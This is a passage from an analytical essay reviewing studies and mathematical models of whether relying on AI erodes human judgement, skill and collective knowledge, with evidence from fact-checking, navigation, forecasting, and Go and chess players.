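Some methods of checking apply to many subjects. One is lateral reading, or leaving a web page to see what other sources say about it. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) compared historians, students and professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers left unfamiliar sites quickly and judged them well, while the historians often stayed on the page and were misled by its professional appearance. Years of evaluating historical documents had not taught them to judge websites. By the same reasoning, a historian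 who let AI check websites for her wouldn't necessarily become worse at judging a medieval charter.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who check news with AI become better or worse at checking it alone. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so it was very reliable.

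Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average when people talked to the chatbot. When they judged new items immediately afterwards, they did worse each time, and by week 4 they were 15.3 points less accurate than in the first session. Nearly all of the fall came from fake items. Accuracy on real items barely changed, though it should have risen if people had simply become more willing to believe everything.

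The judgements people made at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, suggest that the larger fall in accuracy after using it was not a loss of skill. If they had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done badly before using the chatbot as well as after. Two weeks after their last conversation with it, they were 6.8 points less accurate on these early judgements than at the beginning of the study, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger fall. As Trattner notes, their study had no comparison group that kept judging news without AI, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the chatbot.

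Trattner also summarises a study that randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of checking health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first. Another saw the evidence and had to record its own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. A third practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI. The odds of a right answer were about 21% lower for people who had recorded their own judgement first than for people who had seen the verdict first. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 38% lower to slightly higher. The study had no group that skipped practice, so it can't show whether anyone's ability to check claims rose or fell.

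Both studies tested near transfer at most, since participants practised on and then judged the same kind of material, either news pictures or health claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether a month of letting AI check the news makes people worse at checking a budget or a diagnosis.

### What earlier tools did

Calculators, satellite navigation and search engines each took over a mental task for a great many people. If losing one ability through disuse easily weakened others, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

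Calculators did little harm even to arithmetic. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that students who used them generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hinder those skills. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found mixed results when students took tests without calculators, but no case in which calculators had hindered their mathematical skills. However, schools kept teaching arithmetic alongside calculators, so these studies are weaker evidence of what happens when a tool replaces practice.

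Satellite navigation provides better evidence of loss. *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Thirteen of the drivers were retested three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. But 13 people is a tiny sample, and the decline was in navigation, the skill the drivers had handed over. The study doesn't show that they became worse at managing money or judging an argument.

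Search engines' reputation for damaging memory comes largely from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer and remembered less of it if they believed the computer would save it. Another experiment found that hard questions made people think of computers, but this result failed to replicate when Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 prominent social-science experiments in 2018. They did not test the finding about saved information. Even if that finding holds, people forgot only the particular facts they expected to find again. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) found that saving one file helped people learn the contents of the next, so offloading one task can free the mind for another.

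As far as these studies show, the losses were limited to the ability that the tool had replaced. But most of the researchers measured only that ability, so they could have missed modest losses in other abilities.

General AI may not follow the same pattern, however. The position paper *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that earlier tools supported separate mental functions, while generative AI does the explaining, weighing and recommending itself. A calculator can't do most of a person's thinking, so the person still does it. A driver who follows satellite navigation still decides where to go and whether the trip is worthwhile, but someone planning a holiday with a general AI can hand over those decisions too. If this is right, experience with earlier tools is evidence against spillover but offers little reassurance about wholesale delegation.

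### How far AI has reached into judgement

According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, people already turn to AI for essays, information, life advice, mental-health advice and companionship. Wholesale delegation would extend beyond these uses if AI were also good at judgement, because people would then have a reason to leave harder questions to it.

Forecasting is a good test because forecasters must commit to an answer without a rule that gives it. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI programs on the same questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every program. On ForecastBench,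 another comparison, AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, July).

AI has a clear lead in diagnosis, at least on simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and they scored 47%. The comparison on the hard cases favours the AI a little, because a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist.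 Neither set required the physicians to examine a real patient.

AI can also decide what is worth investigating. Scientists often call this skill "taste", and they learn it slowly, partly by running experiments that lead nowhere. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

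In all three areas, judgements can be checked. The predicted event happens or doesn't, the test cases have a known diagnosis, and the experiments produce a measurable result. Researchers can therefore score AI's judgement, and developers can train it to improve. There may never be an agreed way to score decisions such as whether to forgive a friend or how to divide a public budget. AI's success at forecasting doesn't show that it is equally good at these. But people can hand over a judgement without proof that AI is better at it. Sharma and colleagues found that users asked AI for a verdict on their own moral conduct.

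AI is also still unreliable at some things almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

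These failures give people a reason to stay involved, especially in visual tasks. But noticing what is in a picture usually takes little judgement. A building inspector could spend her days correcting an AI's description of a crack while leaving it to decide whether the building is safe, and so lose practice at the part of her job that takes the most expertise.

Wholesale delegation would also look much like spillover in national statistics. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Entrance examinations cover several subjects, so a lower total could mean either that a general ability had weakened or that students had used AI for homework in every subject and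 lost practice in each. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare subjects in which the same student did and didn't use AI.

### Judgements people might keep

Gutoreva and colleagues propose that people keep responsibility for setting goals, interpreting the situation and making decisions that depend on values, while AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. They present no evidence that people will stick to this division of work.

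Human judgement is most likely to survive in decisions about a person's own values, because AI can't settle these the way it can settle a diagnosis. For the eighty-year-old patient with a shadow on the lung, an AI may know better than any doctor how likely a biopsy is to find cancer or cause an injury. It may even predict correctly which risk the patient would choose. But how much a few extra years are worth compared with a bad month in hospital is partly up to the patient, and correctly predicting the patient's choice doesn't replace making it.

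People may also keep making judgements that depend on things they have never put into words. A manager who has worked with two colleagues for years knows which of them will cope with bad news, but would struggle to explain how she knows. But this advantage shrinks as people give AI access to more of their messages and meetings.

Neither reason guarantees that people will keep making these judgements themselves. People often settle on a view only after arguing with themselves about it, and Rousse worries that someone who asks AI to write out a position may never do that. The patient's preference could then come from whichever argument the AI put first.

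Judgements about values also depend on judgements about facts. To choose sensibly, the patient has to understand what the risks mean, notice if one of them sounds wrong, and ask whether there is an alternative to a biopsy now, such as repeating the scan in three months. Someone who has lost the ability to form a view or check an answer could still choose freely between the options an AI offers, but might not notice that a reasonable one is missing. Researchers could measure this by having an AI leave out a good option and comparing how often heavy and light AI users ask about it, first in subjects where they normally rely on AI and then in subjects where they don't.

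## Could the loss feed on itself and become hard to reverse?

The fourth condition for collapse is that the loss feeds on itself and is hard to reverse. Someone who gets worse at a task gains more by handing it to an AI, so she might hand it over more often, practise less and get worse still.

But a loop like this can level off before she loses all her skill. Suppose she first loses 10 points of skill, and each lost point leads her to delegate enough to lose another half a point. Her losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and she ends up 20 points down. If each lost point instead leads her to lose another 1.1 points, the losses grow until she has no skill left.

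Nobody has followed users of general AI long enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, so the evidence comes mainly from mathematical models. A model can show which assumptions lead to a tipping point, but not whether people behave as assumed.

### Practice and forgetting

The model closest to the strong claim comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. It tracks human capability H and the delegation share D, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares H with the capability of the AI, K. Two equations give the rates at which H and D change:

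dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term in the top equation represents learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster when they have some skill to build on (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant ε, set to 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second term represents forgetting, at a rate set by β. People forget faster when they delegate a larger share of tasks and when they have more skill to lose.

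In the bottom equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K above H) and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last part represents peer pressure, where D̄ is the population's average delegation share and δ is the strength of its influence. The factor D(1 − D) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

It helps to start with people who never change how much they delegate. If we also ignore ε, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

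H = 1 − βD ÷ (α(1 − D))

Skill reaches zero when D, the share of tasks people delegate, equals α ÷ (α + β). If β is half of α, people who delegate half their tasks keep half their skill, but those who delegate two-thirds eventually lose all of it.

That result depends heavily on the form of the equation. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) combines practice and forgetting slightly differently, which makes long-run skill (1 − D) ÷ (1 − D + rD), where r is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The table sets both r and β/α to 0.5.

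| Delegation share | Long-run skill, Park and colleagues | Long-run skill, Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |

The models differ in what happens to people with little skill left. In the first, learning and forgetting both slow down in proportion to skill, so forgetting can outpace learning until no skill remains. In the second, forgetting slows down much more than learning does, so people who still do a tenth of the work always keep some skill. Either model could reasonably describe human memory, and no experiment has compared them. Even including the small constant ε changes the result, raising the skill left at a delegation share of two-thirds from zero to about 0.10.

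When the share of work people delegate is fixed, neither model has a tipping point, because everyone with the same share ends up with the same skill. A tipping point appears when people change how much they delegate in response to how well they and the AI perform. Both models then have two stable outcomes, one where people are fully skilled and delegate nothing, and one where they have no skill and delegate everything. People reach one or the other depending on which side of a boundary they start.

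### Where the claimed threshold comes from

Park and colleagues claim that human capability collapses abruptly once AI capability (K) passes about 0.85. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps with some random variation. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90.

In the equations, the skilled outcome stays stable for every K below 1 and disappears only at 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues explain the difference by saying that random variation pushes some people across the boundary early, but they also write in the supplement that the equations have a threshold near 0.85.

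The starting point probably matters at least as much as the randomness. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and a delegation share of about 0.1. If we start the equations there, with the paper's baseline rates, no randomness and an AI that can do every task, people become fully skilled when K is 0.7, but their skill collapses when K is 0.8. In a diagram in the supplement, however, people who start with a capability of 0.95 and a delegation share of 0.02 keep nearly all their skill at every K below 1. So the 0.85 threshold also depends on how skilled people are when the AI arrives and how much they already rely on it.

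Huang and Vishnoi build this into their main result. They prove that better AI moves the boundary so that more people start on the side that leads to dependence, and that beginners can safely delegate less than experts. In a worked example with invented data, the AI has a skill of 0.8 and a person has a skill of 0.7. If she delegates 20% of her tasks, she is heading for dependence, because the limit for someone like her is below 10%.

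The evidence behind the 0.85 threshold is also thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate separately for students, doctors, drivers and pilots, using one data point for each. They acknowledge that a rate can always be chosen to fit one point. They also counted the 38% of pilots who failed a test as a 38% loss of skill among all pilots. They treated the Turkish students' lower exam scores as a loss that built up over four sessions, although each exam tested what the students had just practised.

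Their larger test used maths scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of people on the internet as the delegation share, and the fit was close (R² = 0.946). But they fitted only the equation for skill and took delegation directly from the internet data, so they did not test whether lost skill leads to more delegation, the feedback that creates the tipping point. Many other things also changed as internet use spread. The average score across OECD countries fell by 11 points from 2003 to 2018 and by another 17 by 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools.

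The fitted rates also imply that skill disappears at a delegation share of about 76%, and 97% of Swedes were online by 2022. Taken literally, the model has the odd implication that Swedish pupils will lose almost all their mathematical ability, although this would take centuries.

Park and colleagues measure K by dividing an AI model's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold is real, AI passed it more than three years ago, and no obvious collapse has followed. That doesn't refute the model, which doesn't specify how many months or years a step lasts for society as a whole, but it does make the threshold hard to use as a warning.

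AI is now better than experts at many well-specified tasks, which puts K at 1 or above for those tasks. At those values, the equations imply that everyone becomes dependent, wherever they start. Chess suggests that both models omit some reasons to keep doing a task yourself. Programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still choose their own moves. In the models, the only lasting reason is that you do the task better than the AI, but people also practise for pleasure, to compete or because their profession requires it.

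### How hard it would be to recover

Park and colleagues argue that dependence is practically irreversible. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of it, even without AI, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

The paper's own equation gives a much shorter recovery time than 2,000 steps: about 92, with no delegation and the baseline rates. The 2,000 figure is based on the initial speed of learning (1 ÷ αε), but people learn faster as their skill returns. A separate analysis in the same paper gives a recovery time of 78 steps. People who delegate everything take about 77 steps to lose nine-tenths of their skill. Cutting ε to a hundredth of its value, as might happen if most teachers and training courses had gone, only doubles the recovery time from 92 steps to about 184.

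In this model, the main obstacle to reversal is that the AI is better than people are, which gives them no reason to start practising. Slow relearning matters less. Reversal is therefore a serious problem of motivation and rules, but people haven't forgotten how to learn. The model leaves out that a loss could become more permanent if only a few people had a skill and never wrote it down, because others might then have nothing to relearn it from.

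### Whether a day of practice a week would be enough

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do some of their work without AI. With K at 0.9, requiring 20% of work to be done unaided raised average capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability and suggest one AI-free day in a five-day week. People who follow the rule still lose about 70% of full capability, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the rule preserves most of it.

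The result also depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. If people do 20% of their tasks and delegate the rest, the equation for a fixed delegation share becomes H = 1 − 4β/α.

| Forgetting relative to learning (β/α) | Skill kept with 20% practice | Practice needed to keep half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 33% |
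| 0.60 | 0 | 55% |

The simulation, which used a ratio of 0.6, probably gave a better result than the table because its AI could do only about 70% of tasks, so people practised more than the rule required. If a general AI could do everything, 20% practice would preserve almost nothing at that ratio. Huang and Vishnoi's formula gives 0.29 for the same case.

We can't tell from the school data which row is right. With the fitted forgetting rate, the confidence interval for the learning rate allows ratios from about 0.11 to 0.5. At the low end, 20% practice preserves 58% of skill, and at the high end it preserves none. Practising regularly is sensible, but the model gives no reliable figure for how much practice is enough.

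Two other simulations in the paper are more informative. In one, the AI failed at random in a quarter of the steps, and people ended up with 2.7 times as much capability as those with a perfectly reliable AI, because each failure made them practise. The other tested whether people freed from one task would get better at another. People had two skills and could spend the time saved on the first practising the second. Their average capability rose slightly when the AI could do only the first task, but they lost both skills when it could do both.

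### Good advice and general knowledge

In these models, a person's own lack of practice causes the loss. A society could also lose knowledge that no single person was responsible for keeping. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case gains both kinds. Most of the benefit she cares about goes to her patient, but she also adds a little to what the whole profession knows. If an AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to study the case, and the profession learns less from it.

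The model measures both kinds of knowledge by their precision, which is higher when people's estimates are less uncertain. P is the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful. It is 68% when precision is 1 and 95% when precision is 4. In slightly simplified notation, a person's payoff is

U = g × P(X) + k × P(X) × P(Y) − eᶜ/c

Here X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of what the person knows about the case, and e is her effort. The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, and the second is the extra value of getting both right. The last is the burden of effort, which rises more steeply when c is larger. Y is the sum of the precisions of what she already knew, what she learns through effort, and the AI's advice. Better advice therefore reduces what she gains from effort, while more general knowledge increases it.

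General knowledge passes to the next generation, whose precision is X′:

1/X′ = 1/(X + m) + s

Here, m is the amount that everyone's effort adds, and s is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. If s is 0.1, effort has to add about 2.7 in each generation to keep X at 4. If it adds only 2, X falls from 4 to 3.75 in the next generation and eventually levels off at about 3.6.

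That example assumes that people's effort stays constant while knowledge declines. In the model, effort pays less as general knowledge declines, so people put in less of it. Whether this leads to a tipping point depends on whether the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when it pays less, is above or below 4.

To see why, suppose general knowledge is already scarce and its precision falls to a quarter. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth, and the reward for effort falls by half. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to a sixty-fourth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling. With an elasticity of exactly 4, they cut it to a sixteenth, which matches the effort needed.

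An elasticity of 4 means that people cut their effort by 94% when its benefit to them halves. That seems extreme for a doctor who needs a licence or a historian who enjoys the work, but perhaps less so for someone filling in a form. Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary widely between fields, so there might be a tipping point in only some of them.

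If the elasticity is above 4, a society with moderately accurate AI can end up with plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting level needed to avoid collapse. Past a certain accuracy, general knowledge eventually disappears whatever the starting level. If the elasticity is below 4, there's no tipping point, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. With perfect advice, knowledge and welfare both fall towards zero, so a gradual decline could end almost as badly as a sudden one.

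### The case for limiting accuracy

In either case, people's long-run welfare eventually falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, though it may rise at first. Early improvements can help people more than the loss of general knowledge hurts them. Later improvements help less because the advice is already good, and losing general knowledge hurts more as it becomes scarcer. At every stage, each person is better off taking the advice, but the harm falls mostly on people who come later.

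Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes two phases. A temporary moratorium on personalised AI advice would let general knowledge recover, and a permanent cap on the advice's accuracy would then keep it at the best level for welfare. This approach works only if enough general knowledge remains to grow back without AI.

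The cap would be difficult to set. When a very large community shares its knowledge, the best accuracy is 1/c of the level that causes complete collapse. A tipping point requires c to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy would be more than 80% of that level. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy but set the cap 25% too high could allow a complete collapse.

A cap would also mean giving today's patients worse advice than they could otherwise get. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others were following it. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic.

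A less painful remedy in the model is to help people share what they learn more effectively, for example through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. This always raises welfare. If AI does the sharing, however, its design matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Such an AI reliably helps people learn only if it updates slowly, and several specialised systems work better than a single global one.

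### Objections to knowledge collapse

Complete collapse depends on the extreme assumption that accurate advice about a case is worthless to someone who lacks general knowledge, since the payoff has no term for P(Y) alone. But a patient who knows no medicine still benefits from taking the right pill. If advice has any value of its own, so does working out a particular case, and people will always put in some effort. General knowledge might then settle at a very low level, but it wouldn't vanish.

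The model also makes everyone in a generation identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change the results on stability. If a few enthusiasts kept studying and sharing what they learned whatever the AI could do, they would add something to X in every generation, which is enough to rule out complete collapse.

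AI could add something too. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension on synthetic data, meaning information that AI generates without human effort. If it adds an amount a in each generation, the equation becomes

1/X′ = 1/(X + m + a) + s

With s at 0.1 and a at 1, general knowledge settles at 2.7 even if people make no effort. The chance that a general estimate is close enough is then 90%, compared with 95% when X is 4. To keep most of the benefit, AI would need to supply only a little more than a third of what people had contributed. More accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge in this version, but only down to a minimum level.

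Kallel and El Louadi think the weakest part of the main model is its assumption that AI adds nothing. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist, and mention similar progress in mathematics. They also suggest that AI could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so people share more of what they learn. In fields like these, the floor could be high. The floor is probably lower in management or politics, where it's harder to tell a new insight from a mistake stated confidently.

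But the model treats knowledge as useful whether people or machines produced it, and it doesn't measure whether anyone could have worked it out alone. AI could produce many new results even as the number of people able to question them fell. So AI's discoveries weaken the case for a collapse of knowledge more than the case for a collapse of judgement.

A less hopeful possibility is that AI could degrade the knowledge it learns from. Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study people who can do the work themselves, use AI or do nothing. The AI gets worse as developers train it on earlier AI output, and *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* reports that welfare can end up lower than it was before AI.

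*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) also describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy an AI. The population did better in the long run when people went back to learning for themselves after a copied answer failed. This naturally slows the loop, but only if people notice the failure, and Shaw and Nave's participants seldom did.

### Shared knowledge since ChatGPT

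The best evidence that people have started to contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to them, and it has since fallen further. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

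This supports the first step of the argument, that people share less when an AI can answer their questions privately. It's much weaker evidence for the rest. Programmers may still be learning by solving the same problems in private chats and company documents, where others can't see the results. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems and sharing those solutions elsewhere.

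Even if effort really fell by a quarter, that needn't lead to collapse. In the earlier example, X stays at 4 when effort adds 2.7 in each generation. If the amount added falls by a quarter, to 2, and stays there, X settles at about 3.6, and the chance that a general estimate is close enough drops from 95% to 94%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large fall in activity on one website can go with a small loss of knowledge. The danger is that people may respond to the loss by contributing still less.

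Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, is more fragile than written answers, which survive when people stop adding to them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models firms that can automate entry-level tasks. Novices normally pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside experts, so automating entry-level work can save money now but slow economic growth later. A junior lawyer who never sits in on a negotiation can't learn from a manual how her senior colleague knew when to stop pushing. Once the last people with such a skill retire, others may have to rediscover it, so the loss of tacit knowledge is the most plausible route to a loss that is hard to reverse. But Ide's result comes from a model, and firms that notice a shortage of experts can start training people again while some experts remain.

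### A model in which AI can also help

Both of the main models so far give AI a mostly harmful effect on human skill or effort. Jolakoski and colleagues leave the direction open. In their model, AI changes the strength of the links between fluid intelligence (reasoning) and crystallised intelligence (knowledge), which normally support each other:

new strength = normal strength + w × R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1)

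R is the AI's capability divided by the human's, and w is the AI's full effect, which can be positive or negative. The paper estimates R at 0.54 for a leading AI model, based on benchmark scores, so that model has 8% of its full effect. An AI equal to a person (R = 1) has half, and one twice as capable has 94%.

If AI makes fluid intelligence fade up to 50% faster but also helps people turn reasoning into lasting knowledge, the outcome depends on how much it helps. The changes below are in points on a scale like an IQ test's.

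| Full boost to learning from reasoning | Change in fluid intelligence | Change in crystallised intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

If the boost is large enough, people know so much more that their reasoning improves despite the direct harm. A tutor that makes students think might have this effect, while a chatbot that hands them answers might make their reasoning worse.

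The same equations can also produce a tipping point. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, both kinds of intelligence decline gradually at first. The stable state disappears only if the full effect of AI is at least 1.23 times the link's normal strength, which is more than enough to cancel the link. With weaker effects, Jolakoski and colleagues found only gradual decline over the range of AI capability they examined, which ends at roughly the performance of a well-educated adult. AI has already passed that level on many tasks.

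The sizes of AI's effects in the model are assumptions, not measurements. With other values, the equations produce cycles in which intelligence rises and falls every 31.5 years. Because the model can produce improvement, decline, collapse or cycles, we can use it to work out what to measure, but not to predict which outcome to expect.

### Telling a tipping point from a gradual decline

Researchers can't tell a collapse from a gradual decline by falling test scores alone, because the two look alike at first. Huang and Vishnoi propose tracking three things over time: how much people delegate, how well they do without AI and how well the AI does alone. Researchers would need to choose the unaided tasks at random, since people who pick their own tend to pick ones they are good at. If there is a tipping point, the skills of people who start out similar but delegate different shares of their work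 should diverge, and better AI should lower the share at which people start to lose skill.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Half the trainees could work without AI for their first six months, and then everyone could use the same AI for several years. If the decline is gradual, the two groups should slowly become alike, because people with the same AI end up with similar habits and skills. If there is a tipping point between the groups, the gap in skill should last or widen. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their mechanism would be in doubt if early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started equally able.

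Another test is to take the AI away and then give it back. Park and colleagues expect people who have lost most of their skill not to regain it after the AI is removed, but in their own equations, people recover if they practise for long enough. How people behave when the AI returns is more informative. If they go straight back to their old delegation share, the break has only delayed the decline. The break has moved some of them across a boundary if they now delegate less and keep improving. Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away from their 13 Norwegian doctors but ended the study without giving it back.

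Slower recovery might also be an early warning of a tipping point. In the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, people take longer to recover from a small setback as they get closer to that point. At a quarter of the distance, they recover about half as fast. Researchers could look for this slowing by testing how quickly workers regain their skill after a few weeks off. But the model leaves out random ups and downs and differences between people, which could hide the signal in real data.

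For general knowledge, Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying workplaces that adopt AI at different times and counting what their staff share publicly. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, and check whether contributions have moved elsewhere. This would show how people respond to AI, but the critical value of 4 is for the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to the reward for it. To estimate this elasticity, researchers could randomly double what some people earn for working out a problem without AI. If the elasticity is 4, they would put in 16 times as much effort. If they put in only twice as much, the elasticity would be 1, well below the level at which this model has a tipping point.

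## Can people and institutions keep judgement in practice?

The fifth condition for a collapse is that every safeguard fails. Board games are a good place to look for safeguards that have worked, because machines have outplayed people at them for years. Computers overtook the best chess players around 2000 and the best Go players in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Anyone with a laptop can now get a better move than a champion would find.

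### Go and chess after the machines won

Professional Go players have got better since programs surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed in the 66 years before superhuman programs appeared, but rose sharply afterwards.

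A typical move now lost the player an estimated 0.6 percentage points less than before. Players improved most at the move where a game first departed from every earlier game in the records. Those moves used to be 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. Players also made these new moves earlier in the game.

Memorising the program's moves, which would take little judgement, does not seem to fully explain the improvement. The improvement also appears among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21.

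Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of games that often last more than 200. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player, concludes from the same data that AI has made very little difference. The gain per move looks small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, they would be worth about 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved. Even if TuesdayBornWhale is right, there is no sign that players got worse.

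In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. One commentator, a top professional, said even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of training with AI. Three games by one player are weak evidence, and Shin Jin-seo said he couldn't be sure of winning consistently, but the second game shows how memory and judgement can work together. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a standard AI sequence for more than 50 moves without error. Later he started a fight he had planned to avoid, and won it.

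Chess players improved more gradually than Go players. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021 and found steady gains, with no clear jump after a new generation of programs arrived in the late 2010s. It suggests there was no jump because chess programs were already far ahead of people by then, whereas Go programs went from much weaker than professionals to much stronger within a few years. Play got worse in 2020 and 2021, possibly because games were faster or because people played from home during the pandemic.

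The best evidence that computers caused some of the improvement in chess comes from the Cold War. Chess computers went on sale in the West in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference in access and found that players with computers improved more, because they no longer depended on finding a human partner. But they didn't learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make those mistakes.

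### A button that shows the best move

Many of the professionals in these studies learned to play before the strongest programs existed. Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 young Go players in Seoul, worries about players who started later. In the Kyunghyang Shinmun interview *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, he warned that children who keep getting quick answers from AI can lose the ability to think for themselves.

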